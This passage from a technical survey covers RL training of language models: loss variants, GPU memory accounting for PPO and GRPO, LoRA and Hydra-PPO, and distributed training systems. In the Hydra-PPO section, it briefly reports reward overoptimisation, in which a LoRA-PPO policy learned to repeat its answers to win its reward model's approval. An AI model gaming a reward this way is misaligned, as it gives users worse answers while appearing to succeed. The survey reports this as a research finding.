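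The largest controlled comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model with automatically checked maths rewards. To separate a method's speed from its limit, they fitted each run with

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the share of held-out problems solved after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share solved at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half its gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the climb. A method with a high $B$ can be ahead early in training and still be overtaken by one with a higher $A$.

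Starting from a GRPO-like baseline with neither critic nor KL term, they changed one thing at a time:

| Choice | Effect in the first comparison |
|---|---|
| Replacing DAPO's loss by CISPO or GSPO | much higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Leaving out prompts whose responses all got the same reward | higher ceiling |
| Retiring prompts that the policy solves at least 90% of the time | higher ceiling |
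| Dividing advantages by the group's spread, the batch's, or neither | about the same |

GSPO computes one importance ratio for a whole response. CISPO keeps a ratio for each token but caps it and uses it only to weight that token's gradient. A token that PPO clips contributes nothing to the gradient, whereas a CISPO token with a ratio of 3 and a cap of 2 still contributes with a weight of 2.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one by one, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of the differences in the ceiling disappeared. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly reduced efficiency, lowering $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. Three repeats of the same recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling, so small gains in this field may be noise. Some of the choices mattered greatly in the weaker baseline, however, so they seem to compensate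 for one another when one is removed. CISPO was also less sensitive than DAPO to its clipping setting.

The final 8-billion-parameter run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and followed the curve fitted to its first half. Training can therefore stay stable for that long without a critic or a KL penalty. No run in the comparison added either one back, so the results don't show that they hurt.

Smaller studies also favour simple methods. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that PPO's plain loss without a critic beat more elaborate methods after only two additions: computing the advantage from the group's mean and the whole batch's standard deviation, and averaging the loss over tokens. Averaging over tokens helped base models more than models that had already been through alignment training. Ratio clipping itself may do harm late in a run. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026),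 a model training on maths began to lose its ability to solve problems within 256 attempts, but a branch of the run that switched from uniform to adaptive clipping at step 600 preserved that ability.

Some recent work still uses the KL term. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found that removing it barely changed the final score, but kept it in the large run for stability. *EPIC* (2026) used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a gradient-clipping threshold of 1 and no entropy bonus, while the adaptive-clipping study set its KL coefficient to zero. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty also steadied training when the responses came from much older versions of the policy.

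Almost all of this recent evidence comes from training with rewards that a program can check. The case for keeping the penalty is stronger with a learned reward model, which the policy can exploit.

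## Fitting a 7-billion-parameter PPO run into GPU memory

The critic and the reference model help keep PPO stable, but they take up GPU memory in addition to the policy and the reward model. How much memory each model takes depends mostly on whether the run trains it or leaves it frozen.

### Sixteen bytes for every trained parameter

A GPU that only runs a model has to store its weights, at 2 bytes each in BF16 or FP16. Training needs much more. With the usual optimiser, Adam or its variant AdamW, mixed-precision training stores five numbers for every parameter:

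| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weight in BF16 | 2 |
| Gradient in BF16 | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight in FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient in FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of its square in FP32 | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, use the same two figures, 16 bytes for a trained parameter and 2 for a frozen one. For PPO with four models of 7 billion parameters each, they give:

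| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

An A100, the GPU used in most of the experiments below, has at most 80 GB, so this run needs at least four of them before it processes any tokens. The two trained models account for 89% of the total memory, so shrinking the frozen models helps little until the trained models' memory use is reduced.

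*BitSparse* (2026) describes a set-up that needs only 4 bytes per weight instead of 16. It uses Muon, an optimiser that keeps one running average per weight instead of two, and updates each weight as soon as its gradient is ready, so memory never has to hold all the gradients at once. That would cut the memory for a trained 7B model from 112 GB to 28 GB. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because 4 bytes per weight leaves no room for an FP32 master copy, where updates too small for BF16 can add up. Updating weights one by one also interferes with ordinary gradient clipping, which needs the norm of the whole gradient before any weight is updated.

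### What each response adds

The 252 GB is a fixed cost. The rest grows with the number and length of the responses.

During generation, the policy keeps a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens at every step. Each layer stores two lists of numbers per token, the keys and the values. Llama 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so in 16-bit numbers one token takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 4096 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 524{,}288\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.5\ \text{MB}$$

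The cache for one 800-token sequence takes 0.42 GB. Total cache memory grows in proportion to the number of responses in progress at once (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026), so 512 responses, InstructGPT's batch size, would take 215 GB. Generation software can avoid this by processing the batch in smaller groups, though that takes longer.

During the update, the trainer must store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs to compute gradients. Their size depends heavily on the software. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured 12.5 GB of activations for one 800-token sequence with Llama 7B as both policy and critic.

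The policy's last layer also produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position. With Llama's 32,000-token vocabulary, 800 positions and 4 bytes per score, these scores take up 0.1 GB per sequence. Computing the loss can require several copies of them.

The KV cache and the activations are used in different phases of the step. If the software frees one before it allocates the other, their peak memory use is the larger of the two rather than their sum.

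### Hydra-PPO: one base model in four roles

Santacroce and colleagues wanted to make PPO affordable on a single machine with eight 80 GB A100s. Their starting point was LoRA, which replaces each weight matrix $W$ by

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Training freezes $W$ and changes only the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ sets how thin they are, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 have about 65,000 between them. Only those 65,000 need gradients and optimiser state, so each base weight takes 2 bytes instead of 16.

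LoRA-PPO still loads four base models, two of which are redundant. Because $B$ starts at zero, the policy is initially identical to the reference model, and afterwards the two differ only in the LoRA term. Omitting that term recovers the reference model exactly. The reward model can be recovered from the critic in the same way, since the critic started as a copy of it. Santacroce and colleagues put the memory saving at about 20%, which is roughly what dropping one of the two redundant models should give.

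Hydra-PPO goes down to a single base model. Before PPO begins, one network with two output layers learns to write good answers and to score them, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + 0.1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward model}}$$

(the 0.1 is a setting that generally worked well). PPO then adds two sets of LoRA weights and switches between them:

| Role | LoRA set in use | Output |
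|---|---|---|
| Policy | the policy's | next-token probabilities |
| Critic | the critic's | a value at each token |
| Reference model | none | next-token probabilities |
| Reward model | none | one score |

A variant called Joined Hydra-PPO uses the same LoRA set for the policy and the critic. These are the results per GPU for Llama 7B, with sequences of 800 tokens and a learned reward model:

| Method | Sequences at once | Models, calculated | Models, reported | Activations | Total | Seconds per sample |
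|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO | 1 | 94 GB | 111.8 GB (estimate) | 101.3 GB (estimate) | 220 GB (estimate) | not run |
| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53.5 GB | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.8 GB | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.2 GB | 14.3 GB | 51.4 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 |

The 220 GB estimate is for *each* GPU, so eight GPUs would hold 1,760 GB, seven times the first-principles total. Most of the difference comes from copying, because Santacroce and colleagues used ZeRO-1, which divides the optimiser state among the GPUs but stores all the weights and gradients on every GPU. A trained parameter then takes 2 + 2 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes on each of the eight GPUs, and a frozen one still takes 2. Four 7B models therefore need 77 + 28 = 105 GB per GPU. This falls to the 94 in the table because Llama 7B has 6.7 billion parameters and PyTorch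 usually reports memory in units about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

The same calculation almost exactly matches the memory measured for the three methods, which is some evidence that the 16-and-2 rule works in practice. Rank-128 LoRA on all of Llama's linear layers adds about 320 million trained parameters per set, and the rest of the memory holds base models at 2 bytes a parameter.

The full-PPO row is less reliable. Full PPO ran out of memory on the machine, so Santacroce and colleagues measured it on OPT 1.3B, a smaller and older model, and scaled up the results. The resulting activation figure is eight times as large as LoRA-PPO's for the same sequence, which is hard to explain because LoRA on every layer needs nearly the same intermediate results. The figure may include gradients and temporary buffers. Full PPO clearly doesn't fit on this machine with ZeRO-1, but 220 GB is a rough estimate.

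Hydra-PPO uses slightly more memory than LoRA-PPO in the table because it puts the memory it saves toward a bigger batch. The bigger batch cut generation time from 17.23 to 4.88 seconds per sample, while update time went from 1.52 to 1.59 seconds. A GPU has to read all the weights for each generation step, whether it is writing one response or four, so generating four at a time is close to four times as efficient.

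Sharing restricts the choice of training data and reward-model size. Both output layers need comparison data, so a project can't use a dataset of demonstrations alone for the first stage. The reward model also has to be as large as the policy. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy, and a run like that would save proportionally less memory by sharing.

Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues built a different design, also called Hydra, into *trlX* (2023), an open-source library. This design freezes the policy's lower layers and shares them with the critic and reference model. With half the layers frozen, a 7B policy and its reference model should take about 70 GB instead of 126 GB. Havrilla and colleagues report memory savings of nearly 50% on larger models, with no loss of reward on a simple sentiment task. Freezing all but two layers lowered the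 reward, with larger drops for the larger models.

### What the sharing did to the answers

Santacroce and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the responses and worked out how often each method would beat the others. The figures are percentages, with the 7B results first and the average for OPT 1.3B (on the first two datasets only) in the last column:

| Method | Instructions | Assistant dialogues | Reddit summaries | StackExchange | Average, Llama 7B | Average, OPT 1.3B |
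|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 48.2 | 48.4 | 46.0 | 51.7 | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| LoRA-PPO | 48.8 | 49.0 | 55.5 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Hydra model before PPO | 48.5 | 49.7 | 42.6 | 53.2 | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 50.4 | 52.1 | 43.1 | 40.4 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| Hydra-PPO | 54.1 | 51.0 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 52.3 |

Hydra-PPO outperformed the other methods with Llama. Saving memory shouldn't in itself make a model better, and Santacroce and colleagues point instead to the reward model, which was usually more accurate when trained jointly (for example, 85.5% against 76.8% on the assistant dialogues). With OPT 1.3B, joint training made the starting model clearly worse, and plain LoRA-PPO did best. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small network has too little capacity to both generate text and score it.

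The joined version was unstable, and good settings took several attempts to find. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that sharing one LoRA set amplifies PPO's existing instability. This may be because the critic's gradient changes the same matrices that determine the policy's token probabilities. PPO's clip can stop a token's own contribution to the policy gradient, but it does not limit the critic's gradient. Sharing the base network was harmless by comparison, at least for Llama, because the base is frozen during PPO. Some planners, including *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), still offer a shared policy and critic. *RPEG* treats this option as a change to the model being trained, which seems right given these results.

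LoRA-PPO also overoptimised its reward model on StackExchange. The reward model scored LoRA-PPO's answers above the fine-tuned model's in 90% of cases, while GPT-4 judged them better in 42% and the fine-tuned model's better in 46%. The policy had learned to repeat its answers.

No row in the table is full PPO. The experiment compares cheap methods with each other, and can't tell us what LoRA gives up.

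### When LoRA matches full training

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, came closer to that comparison. They used AlpacaFarm, an open platform for RLHF research whose makers had released a Llama 7B policy trained by full PPO on eight A100s. They trained the same base model against the same human-preference reward model, but used rank-8 LoRA on two A100s. One GPU held the policy and the critic, and the other held the two frozen models.

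A pool of language models judged the answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The fine-tuned starting point won 37.0% of comparisons, the released full-PPO model 46.7%, and the LoRA model 47.5%. The two PPO models look about equal, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the LoRA run lasted 100 steps and the released model had trained for the equivalent of 40. Sun and colleagues lacked the resources for a full-PPO run of their own, so they couldn't train both on the same schedule.

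When they also removed the KL penalty, the LoRA model's win rate was 48.2%. Removing the penalty saved no further memory because LoRA had already eliminated the 14 GB needed for the reference model. They think LoRA itself restrains the policy because most weights can't change. The restraint is loose, however. By step 180, the policy without a penalty had moved six times as far in KL as the one with the standard penalty, and win rates fell when the KL grew too large.

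Factual accuracy fell less with LoRA than with full PPO. In generated biographies, 39.4% of the LoRA model's claims were correct, compared with 34.5% for the released full-PPO model and 39.7% before PPO. The LoRA biographies were also a third shorter, which might explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it, because the LoRA version without a penalty wrote nearly as much as the full-PPO model and still scored 38.4%.

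The best evidence that LoRA can equal full training comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, September 2025). John Schulman and his colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with a GRPO-like algorithm, rewarding correct answers and searching for the best learning rate at each rank. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak performance as full training. A larger run with Qwen3 8B on harder problems gave a similar result.

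Their explanation is that reinforcement learning gives the model very little information to store. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per response, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for this model has 3 million parameters. A learned reward model gives finer scores, but even if it could distinguish 256 levels, each response would carry at most 8 bits, for a total of about 2.6 million, which is still below the number of parameters.

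The argument doesn't cover the critic. Thinking Machines didn't train one, and a critic may need more capacity because it learns a separate prediction at every token, which is closer to supervised learning. The main evidence for using LoRA in PPO with a critic is the two studies from 2023.

To match full training, LoRA also has to cover all the layers, especially the large feed-forward ones that hold most of the parameters, and it needs a higher learning rate. Its best learning rate is about ten times that of full training. Sun and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, so their results may understate what it can do. They also found that step size matters, as the default $\alpha$ of 1 scored about 6 points lower than 64.

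Later results are less tidy:

| Source | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | correct maths answers | rank 1 equals full training |
| Kazakov and Javat | correct maths answers | 73.1% at rank 64, 4.7% at rank 128 |
| *Judging the Judges* | scores from language-model judges | 0.295 with LoRA, 0.330 with full training |

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained with GRPO and found that LoRA collapsed abruptly as the rank rose, while two other kinds of adapter stayed stable over a wider range of settings. Raising the rank adds capacity, so the collapse probably comes from the optimisation. Santacroce and colleagues had used rank 128 without a collapse, though with PPO and a different model.

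*Judging the Judges* (2026) is the closest of these to RLHF, because its rewards come from a learned judgement of quality. Full training scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with three increasingly good reward signals, while LoRA at rank 32 scored 0.295 with all three. The paper attributes this to the adapter's limited capacity, which would count against the bit-counting argument, but an adapter that learns too slowly could produce much the same scores. If the result holds, a team that uses LoRA to save memory may lose the benefit of a better reward model without noticing.

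*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) says that LoRA matches full training in certain cases and that researchers understand it less well in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. This fits the evidence better than the less cautious claim in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey that still calls LoRA surprisingly competitive for reinforcement learning.

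Sources agree that LoRA saves memory but differ on how much. Havrilla and colleagues cut memory use by a factor of three at 6.9 billion parameters. *SRPO* (2026) gives inconsistent figures: in one place LoRA uses 34% of the memory of full training, which would be a 66% saving, but in another the saving is 72–73%. LoRA also cuts the computation in each update by about a third, because the backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights, but it saves none during generation.

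### Recomputing activations and moving state to the CPU

With activation recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, the trainer stores only the input to each layer and runs the layer forward again during the backward pass to recover the other activations. For Llama 7B, the layer inputs take 32 layers × 4,096 values × 2 bytes, or 0.26 MB per token, so an 800-token sequence needs 0.21 GB per model plus working space for one layer. The two models in LoRA-PPO needed 12.5 GB for a sequence of the same length, so the training run probably stored nearly all the activations.

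Recomputation adds one forward pass to each update. For a model with $P$ parameters processing $T$ tokens, a forward pass takes about $2PT$ operations and a backward pass about $4PT$, so recomputation raises an update from $6PT$ to $8PT$, a third more. Generation and scoring take as long as before, so if updates make up half of each step, the step becomes about a sixth longer. This is usually worthwhile for long responses, since the run may not fit in memory without recomputation.

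Offloading moves data the GPU doesn't currently need into the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper. The best candidates are the FP32 numbers, which are needed only when the optimiser updates the weights. They make up 12 of the 16 bytes, so moving them takes 168 GB off the GPUs in the 7B run and leaves 84 GB.

If the CPU performs the weight update, 14 GB of gradients must be copied from the GPU and 14 GB of new weights copied back for each trained model. At the nominal 32 GB per second of an A100's connection, that takes nearly a second. With InstructGPT's eight minibatches, the transfers for the two trained models would take about 14 seconds per step, plus the CPU's computing time. This is tolerable when a step lasts several minutes. Frozen models are even easier to move because they are needed only for scoring, and loading both takes about a second.

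Published estimates often include the memory saved by offloading and recomputation but omit how much these slow training. *RAST* (2025), for example, assumes that all optimiser state sits in CPU memory and that recomputation leaves 12 to 25 GB of activations per GPU, but doesn't report the slowdown. It also counts a critic in a GRPO run, although GRPO doesn't use one.

### What removing the critic saves

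Dropping the critic reduces the 252 GB total by 112 GB. Offloading the FP32 values reduces it by 168 GB but adds data transfers to every update. Dropping the critic also reduces computation, because it removes a forward pass and an update. Excluding generation and the reference and reward models, a PPO step needs $16PT$ operations with the critic and $8PT$ without it.

Li and colleagues measured most of this saving, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight A100s. Their baseline was PPO on maths problems with automatically checked answers, and neither run had a KL penalty. In the other run they *froze* a critic that earlier training had produced, and used its scores as the reward:

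| Per step | PPO with a trained critic | Frozen critic |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 181 s | 176 s |
| Critic's forward pass | 38 s | 37 s |
| Policy update | 160 s | 156 s |
| Critic update | 151 s | none |
| Whole step | 582 s | 421 s |
| Memory reserved per GPU | 32.4 GB | 23.0 GB |
| Memory in use at the peak, per GPU | 22.0 GB | 18.9 GB |

Freezing should save 14 bytes per parameter, or 7.0 GB on each of the eight GPUs. Li and colleagues measured a 9.4 GB drop in reserved memory and attribute the other 2.4 GB to activations. The agreement between the estimate and the drop in reserved memory may be partly luck, because peak memory in use fell by only 3.1 GB. The time saving is clearer, with a 300-step run taking 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. Removing the critic should save another 1 GB per GPU and 37 seconds per step.

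In exchange, GRPO needs several responses to every prompt. Generating them takes time but needn't raise peak memory, since the rollout engine can generate them one after another. Li and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt in both runs, so their comparison doesn't show the extra time.

Instability was the other reason many researchers gave up the critic. In Li and colleagues' experience, the instability came from making multiple updates on each batch. Their PPO runs failed with between 2 and 16 updates per batch, but trained stably for hundreds of steps with one. This weakens the case for dropping the critic when a team has enough memory to keep it.

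A frozen critic is a compromise that takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter, but it has to be trained first. Li and colleagues spent 939 GPU-hours on that training, and each 300-step run saves 107, so it takes about nine runs to recover the time. This estimate is pessimistic because the same preparation also produced their starting policy. Accuracy averaged 47.2% to 47.4% with the frozen critic and 48.3% with ordinary PPO.

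### The account for an 8-billion-parameter GRPO run

By 2026 a typical research run looks different. Li and colleagues note that recent reasoning systems train without a critic, and models of about 8 billion parameters are common in published experiments. Qwen3 8B with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, the set-up of Thinking Machines' larger test, is a reasonable example:

| | PPO, Llama 7B | GRPO, 8B, learned reward and KL penalty | GRPO, 8B, verifiable reward, no KL penalty |
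|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Critic | 112 GB | none | none |
| Reference model | 14 GB | 16 GB | none |
| Reward model | 14 GB | 16 GB | none |
| Total before any response | 252 GB | 160 GB | 128 GB |

The fixed cost has halved in the last column, while the cost of each response has gone up:

| Per response | Llama 7B, 800 tokens | Qwen3 8B, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
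| KV cache | 0.42 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Layer inputs kept for recomputation | 0.21 GB | 2.4 GB |
| Scores over the vocabulary, in FP32 | 0.10 GB | 5.0 GB |

The KV cache grew least because Qwen3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values. This cuts the cache to 0.15 MB per token. The vocabulary scores grew most because the vocabulary is almost five times as large and the response is ten times as long. A trainer can avoid the resulting memory spike by computing the scores for a few hundred tokens at a time.

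LoRA reduces memory use more than any of this. The frozen base takes 16 GB, a rank-32 adapter and its optimiser state take about 1.5 GB, and the reference model takes no extra memory, as in Hydra-PPO. Even if the rollout engine keeps its own 16 GB copy of the weights, one 80 GB GPU has about 46 GB left, enough to generate about 38 full-length responses at once. A learned reward model of the same size would take another 16 GB.

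According to Thinking Machines, leading models have more than a trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a trillion-parameter policy fills 200 of these GPUs, and even the frozen weights used for LoRA fill 25.

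## Dividing the run across many GPUs: HybridFlow and asynchronous training

Training a 70-billion-parameter policy requires 1,120 GB of memory, which fills 14 80-GB GPUs before the policy processes any tokens. Pretraining also uses many GPUs, but it repeats one operation on one model, whereas a PPO step combines generation, scoring and training across four models. These operations don't suit the same arrangement of GPUs. Training is limited by a GPU's arithmetic speed because it processes all the tokens of a response at once. During generation, the GPU has to read all its weights to add one token to each response, so memory speed is the limit.

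The models also depend on one another. The reward model can't score a response until the policy finishes it, and the update needs the scores, so GPUs that hold only the reward model are idle for most of the step. Responses differ in length too, and a batch isn't complete until its longest response is finished.

### How much of a step generation takes

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, timed PPO with Llama 2 models and a learned reward model on batches of 1,024 prompts. They compared their open-source library with a tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier system that keeps all four models on the same GPUs:

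| Model | GPUs | DeepSpeed-Chat, total | Share spent generating | OpenRLHF, total | Share spent generating | OpenRLHF's weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 855 s | 69% | 471 s | 56% | 4 s |
| 13B | 32 | 1,529 s | 75% | 609 s | 61% | 10 s |
| 34B | 32 | 3,635 s | 48% | 1,526 s | 47% | 35 s |
| 70B | 32 | 10,407 s | 33% | 4,489 s | 50% | 112 s |

In a separate profile of the 7B model, generation took 80% of the time. The share depends on the software, the length of the responses and what else the step includes. In Li and colleagues' 2026 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, generation took 31% of a PPO step, and 42% once they stopped training the critic.

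Generation takes this long, although it needs only about a third as much arithmetic as the update, because it uses the GPU inefficiently. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) report that generation typically achieves about 10% of what the GPU could do. If the update reaches 40%, a reasonable assumption, the ratio of generation time to update time is 1/0.1 to 3/0.4, or 10 to 7.5, and generation takes 57% of their combined time.

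### Four ways to split a 70-billion-parameter model

Data parallelism gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients, which keeps the copies identical. This method isn't enough on its own here, because no GPU in these experiments has 1,120 GB of memory.

With optimiser-state sharding (ZeRO-1, used in Santacroce and colleagues' runs), each GPU stores and updates only a slice of the FP32 numbers. Later stages of ZeRO also shard the gradients and then the weights. Once the weights are sharded, GPUs must fetch each layer's weights from one another during every pass.

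Tensor parallelism cuts every weight matrix into pieces. With eight GPUs, each computes an eighth of a layer, and they combine their results before continuing. This takes so much communication that engineers usually keep it inside one machine. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a cluster whose links ran at 600 GB per second inside a machine and 25 GB per second between machines.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers into stages that run on different GPUs. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so four stages would hold 20 each. Each stage sends the next only the output of its last layer, which is little data, but later stages sit idle until the first results arrive.

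Large runs combine these methods. On 64 GPUs, a 70B model's training state takes:

| Layout | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| 64 full copies | 1,120 GB |
| 64 copies, optimiser state sharded | 293 GB |
| 64 copies, optimiser state and gradients sharded | 155 GB |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights all sharded | 17.5 GB |
| 8-way tensor, 4-way pipeline, 2 copies | 35 GB |
| 8-way tensor, 4-way pipeline, 2 copies, optimiser state sharded | 22 GB |

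Generation needs only the 140 GB of 16-bit weights and the KV cache, so it works better with the model split into fewer pieces and more copies running. Eight-way tensor parallelism with eight copies would put 17.5 GB of weights on each GPU and avoid the pipeline. Sheng and colleagues measured the effect with smaller models on 16 GPUs, using an eight-way split for training. Switching to a two-way split for generation cut generation time by 60.3% for a 7B model, and a four-way split cut it by 36.4% for a 13B model. Splitting the models into even fewer pieces didn't help further, because each GPU had to hold a larger KV cache.

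### Moving 140 GB at every step

When generation runs on separate GPUs, those GPUs need the new weights after each update. For a 70B model, the weights take up 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB. Sending one copy over a single 25 GB per second link takes 5.6 seconds, and sending eight copies one after another takes 45 seconds. If eight senders each transmit an eighth of the model in parallel, one copy takes 0.7 seconds.

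Transfers can be much slower in practice. OpenRLHF's 112 seconds for the 70B model works out to 1.25 GB per second, if the step had a single transfer. The rate for its 7B model was 3.2 GB per second. Gathering the pieces of the model from the trainer and rearranging them for the rollout engine also takes time, so a network's nominal speed is a poor guide to how long a transfer will take.

Sheng and colleagues, citing OpenRLHF, say that the transfer can take up to 36.4% of a step when training and generation use different GPUs. OpenRLHF's table gives only 2.5% for the 70B model, or about 112 seconds of a 75-minute step. Both figures could be right, because a transfer of the same length would take about 37% of a five-minute step. Adding GPUs shortens the rest of the step more easily than it shortens the transfer.

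Newer software has made the transfer much faster. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an open-source training system and times it on H100 clusters. An ordinary broadcast, which sends all the weights to every GPU, took 58.3 seconds for a 744-billion-parameter model and 53.3 seconds for a trillion-parameter model. The times fell to 8.5 and 7.2 seconds when many trainer GPUs instead wrote directly into each receiving GPU's memory, sending only the weights it needed. With a single machine on each side, however, this method was up to 70% slower than a broadcast.

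Miles can also send only the bytes that changed, which are a small fraction of the total because most updates are too small to change a weight's 16-bit version. With LoRA, the trainer only has to send the adapter.

### How HybridFlow places the models

HybridFlow, released as the verl library, trains the policy and generates responses with it on the same GPUs, so it doesn't have to send the new weights to a separate set of machines. The name refers to its control software, in which one central program decides which model does what and when, while each model's GPUs run their own distributed program. This lets an engineer write a PPO step in eight lines of code and change a few of them to switch to an algorithm without a critic.

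The other models can share the policy's GPUs or have their own. Models that share GPUs take turns, while models on separate GPUs can work at the same time but also sit idle more. There are 15 ways to group four models. For each grouping, HybridFlow tries different numbers of GPUs and simulates the length of a step. In each stage it adds up the times of models that share GPUs and takes the longest time among the separate groups. It then picks the fastest plan. The search takes at most half an hour, and in the tests these placements were best:

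| Models | GPUs | Fastest placement |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same size | 16 to 64 | all on the same GPUs |
| All four 34B | 96 to 128 | policy and reference model on one half, critic and reward model on the other |
| All four 13B | 128 | 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the critic, 16 each for the other two |
| 13B policy and reference model, 70B critic and reward model | 128 | critic on 64, the other three on the remaining 64 |

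Sharing GPUs between models works best on small clusters because each model can keep all the GPUs busy. On 128 GPUs, a batch of 1,024 prompts leaves only eight prompts per GPU, so giving each model fewer GPUs and running several models at once works better.

### Rearranging the weights between training and generation

Using the same GPUs for both phases still leaves the problem of two layouts. Suppose four GPUs each hold a quarter of the model for training, and generation uses two copies, each split into two halves:

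| GPU | Training | Generation, usual numbering | Generation, HybridFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B | A and B |
| 2 | B | C and D | A and B |
| 3 | C | A and B | C and D |
| 4 | D | C and D | C and D |

With the usual numbering, GPU 2 needs C and D to generate but must also keep B for the next update. GPU 3 has the same problem with C. HybridFlow assigns the halves so that every GPU's training quarter is part of its generation half. Each GPU then fetches one quarter from its neighbour and stores nothing twice.

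For the 70B model on 64 GPUs, going from 8-way tensor and 4-way pipeline parallelism to 8-way tensor parallelism, Sheng and colleagues' formulas give:

| Method | Data each GPU receives | Peak memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 138 GB | 140 GB |
| HybridFlow with the usual numbering | 136 GB | 140 GB |
| HybridFlow | 13 GB | 17.5 GB |

An 80 GB GPU can't hold 140 GB of weights at once, so older systems had to collect the model a few layers at a time. With 70B models, HybridFlow cut the transition by up to 78 seconds, or 89%, leaving about 10 seconds.

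### Throughput against the earlier systems

Sheng and colleagues ran PPO with learned reward models on up to 128 A100s, with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured speed, not the quality of the resulting models:

| Earlier system | HybridFlow's average speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.67 times | 7.84 times |
| OpenRLHF | 3.25 times | 5.93 times |
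| NeMo-Aligner | 12.52 times | 20.57 times |

The factor of 20 is due more to NeMo-Aligner than to HybridFlow, because NeMo-Aligner generated text without a KV cache and had to reprocess all earlier tokens for every new one. The comparison with OpenRLHF is more useful, and there HybridFlow ran PPO 1.68 times as fast with 7B models on 128 GPUs.

OpenRLHF gives each model its own GPUs and keeps a second copy of the policy in the rollout engine. This leaves more memory for generation, so each GPU can produce more responses at once, but much of the hardware sits idle. In the 7B test, four GPUs generated for 56% of the step while the other 12 had no work. Hu and colleagues still found OpenRLHF 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, but Sheng and colleagues' averages imply it was only about 1.1 times as fast. These results depend heavily on the test, and each team found its own library fastest.

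Sheng and colleagues also made every response exactly 1,024 tokens long, because some of the older systems couldn't handle uneven lengths efficiently. Their results therefore don't include the time lost when one long response holds up a whole batch.

### Why a long response wastes so many GPUs

Piché and colleagues found that an H100 GPU's throughput with a 7B model rose almost linearly with the number of responses it generated at once, up to 128. As the short responses in a batch finish, the GPU has fewer left to work on, and its throughput falls.

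The usual remedy is to generate a much larger batch and divide it among several updates, but the later updates use responses from an outdated policy. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some GPUs generate responses continuously while others train.

Piché and colleagues simulated 128 GPUs with response lengths spread evenly between one token and the maximum. If all the GPUs generate and then all train, generation produces 18.3 tokens per unit of time and training handles 26.0. Taking turns, they manage

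$$\frac{1}{1/18.3 + 1/26.0} \approx 10.7$$

If 44 GPUs only generate and 84 only train, generation produces 16.9 and training can process 17.1. Both run at the same time, so the system's throughput is the lower of the two, 16.9, or 1.6 times as much. The 44 GPUs nearly match the output of all 128 because each always has 192 responses in progress.

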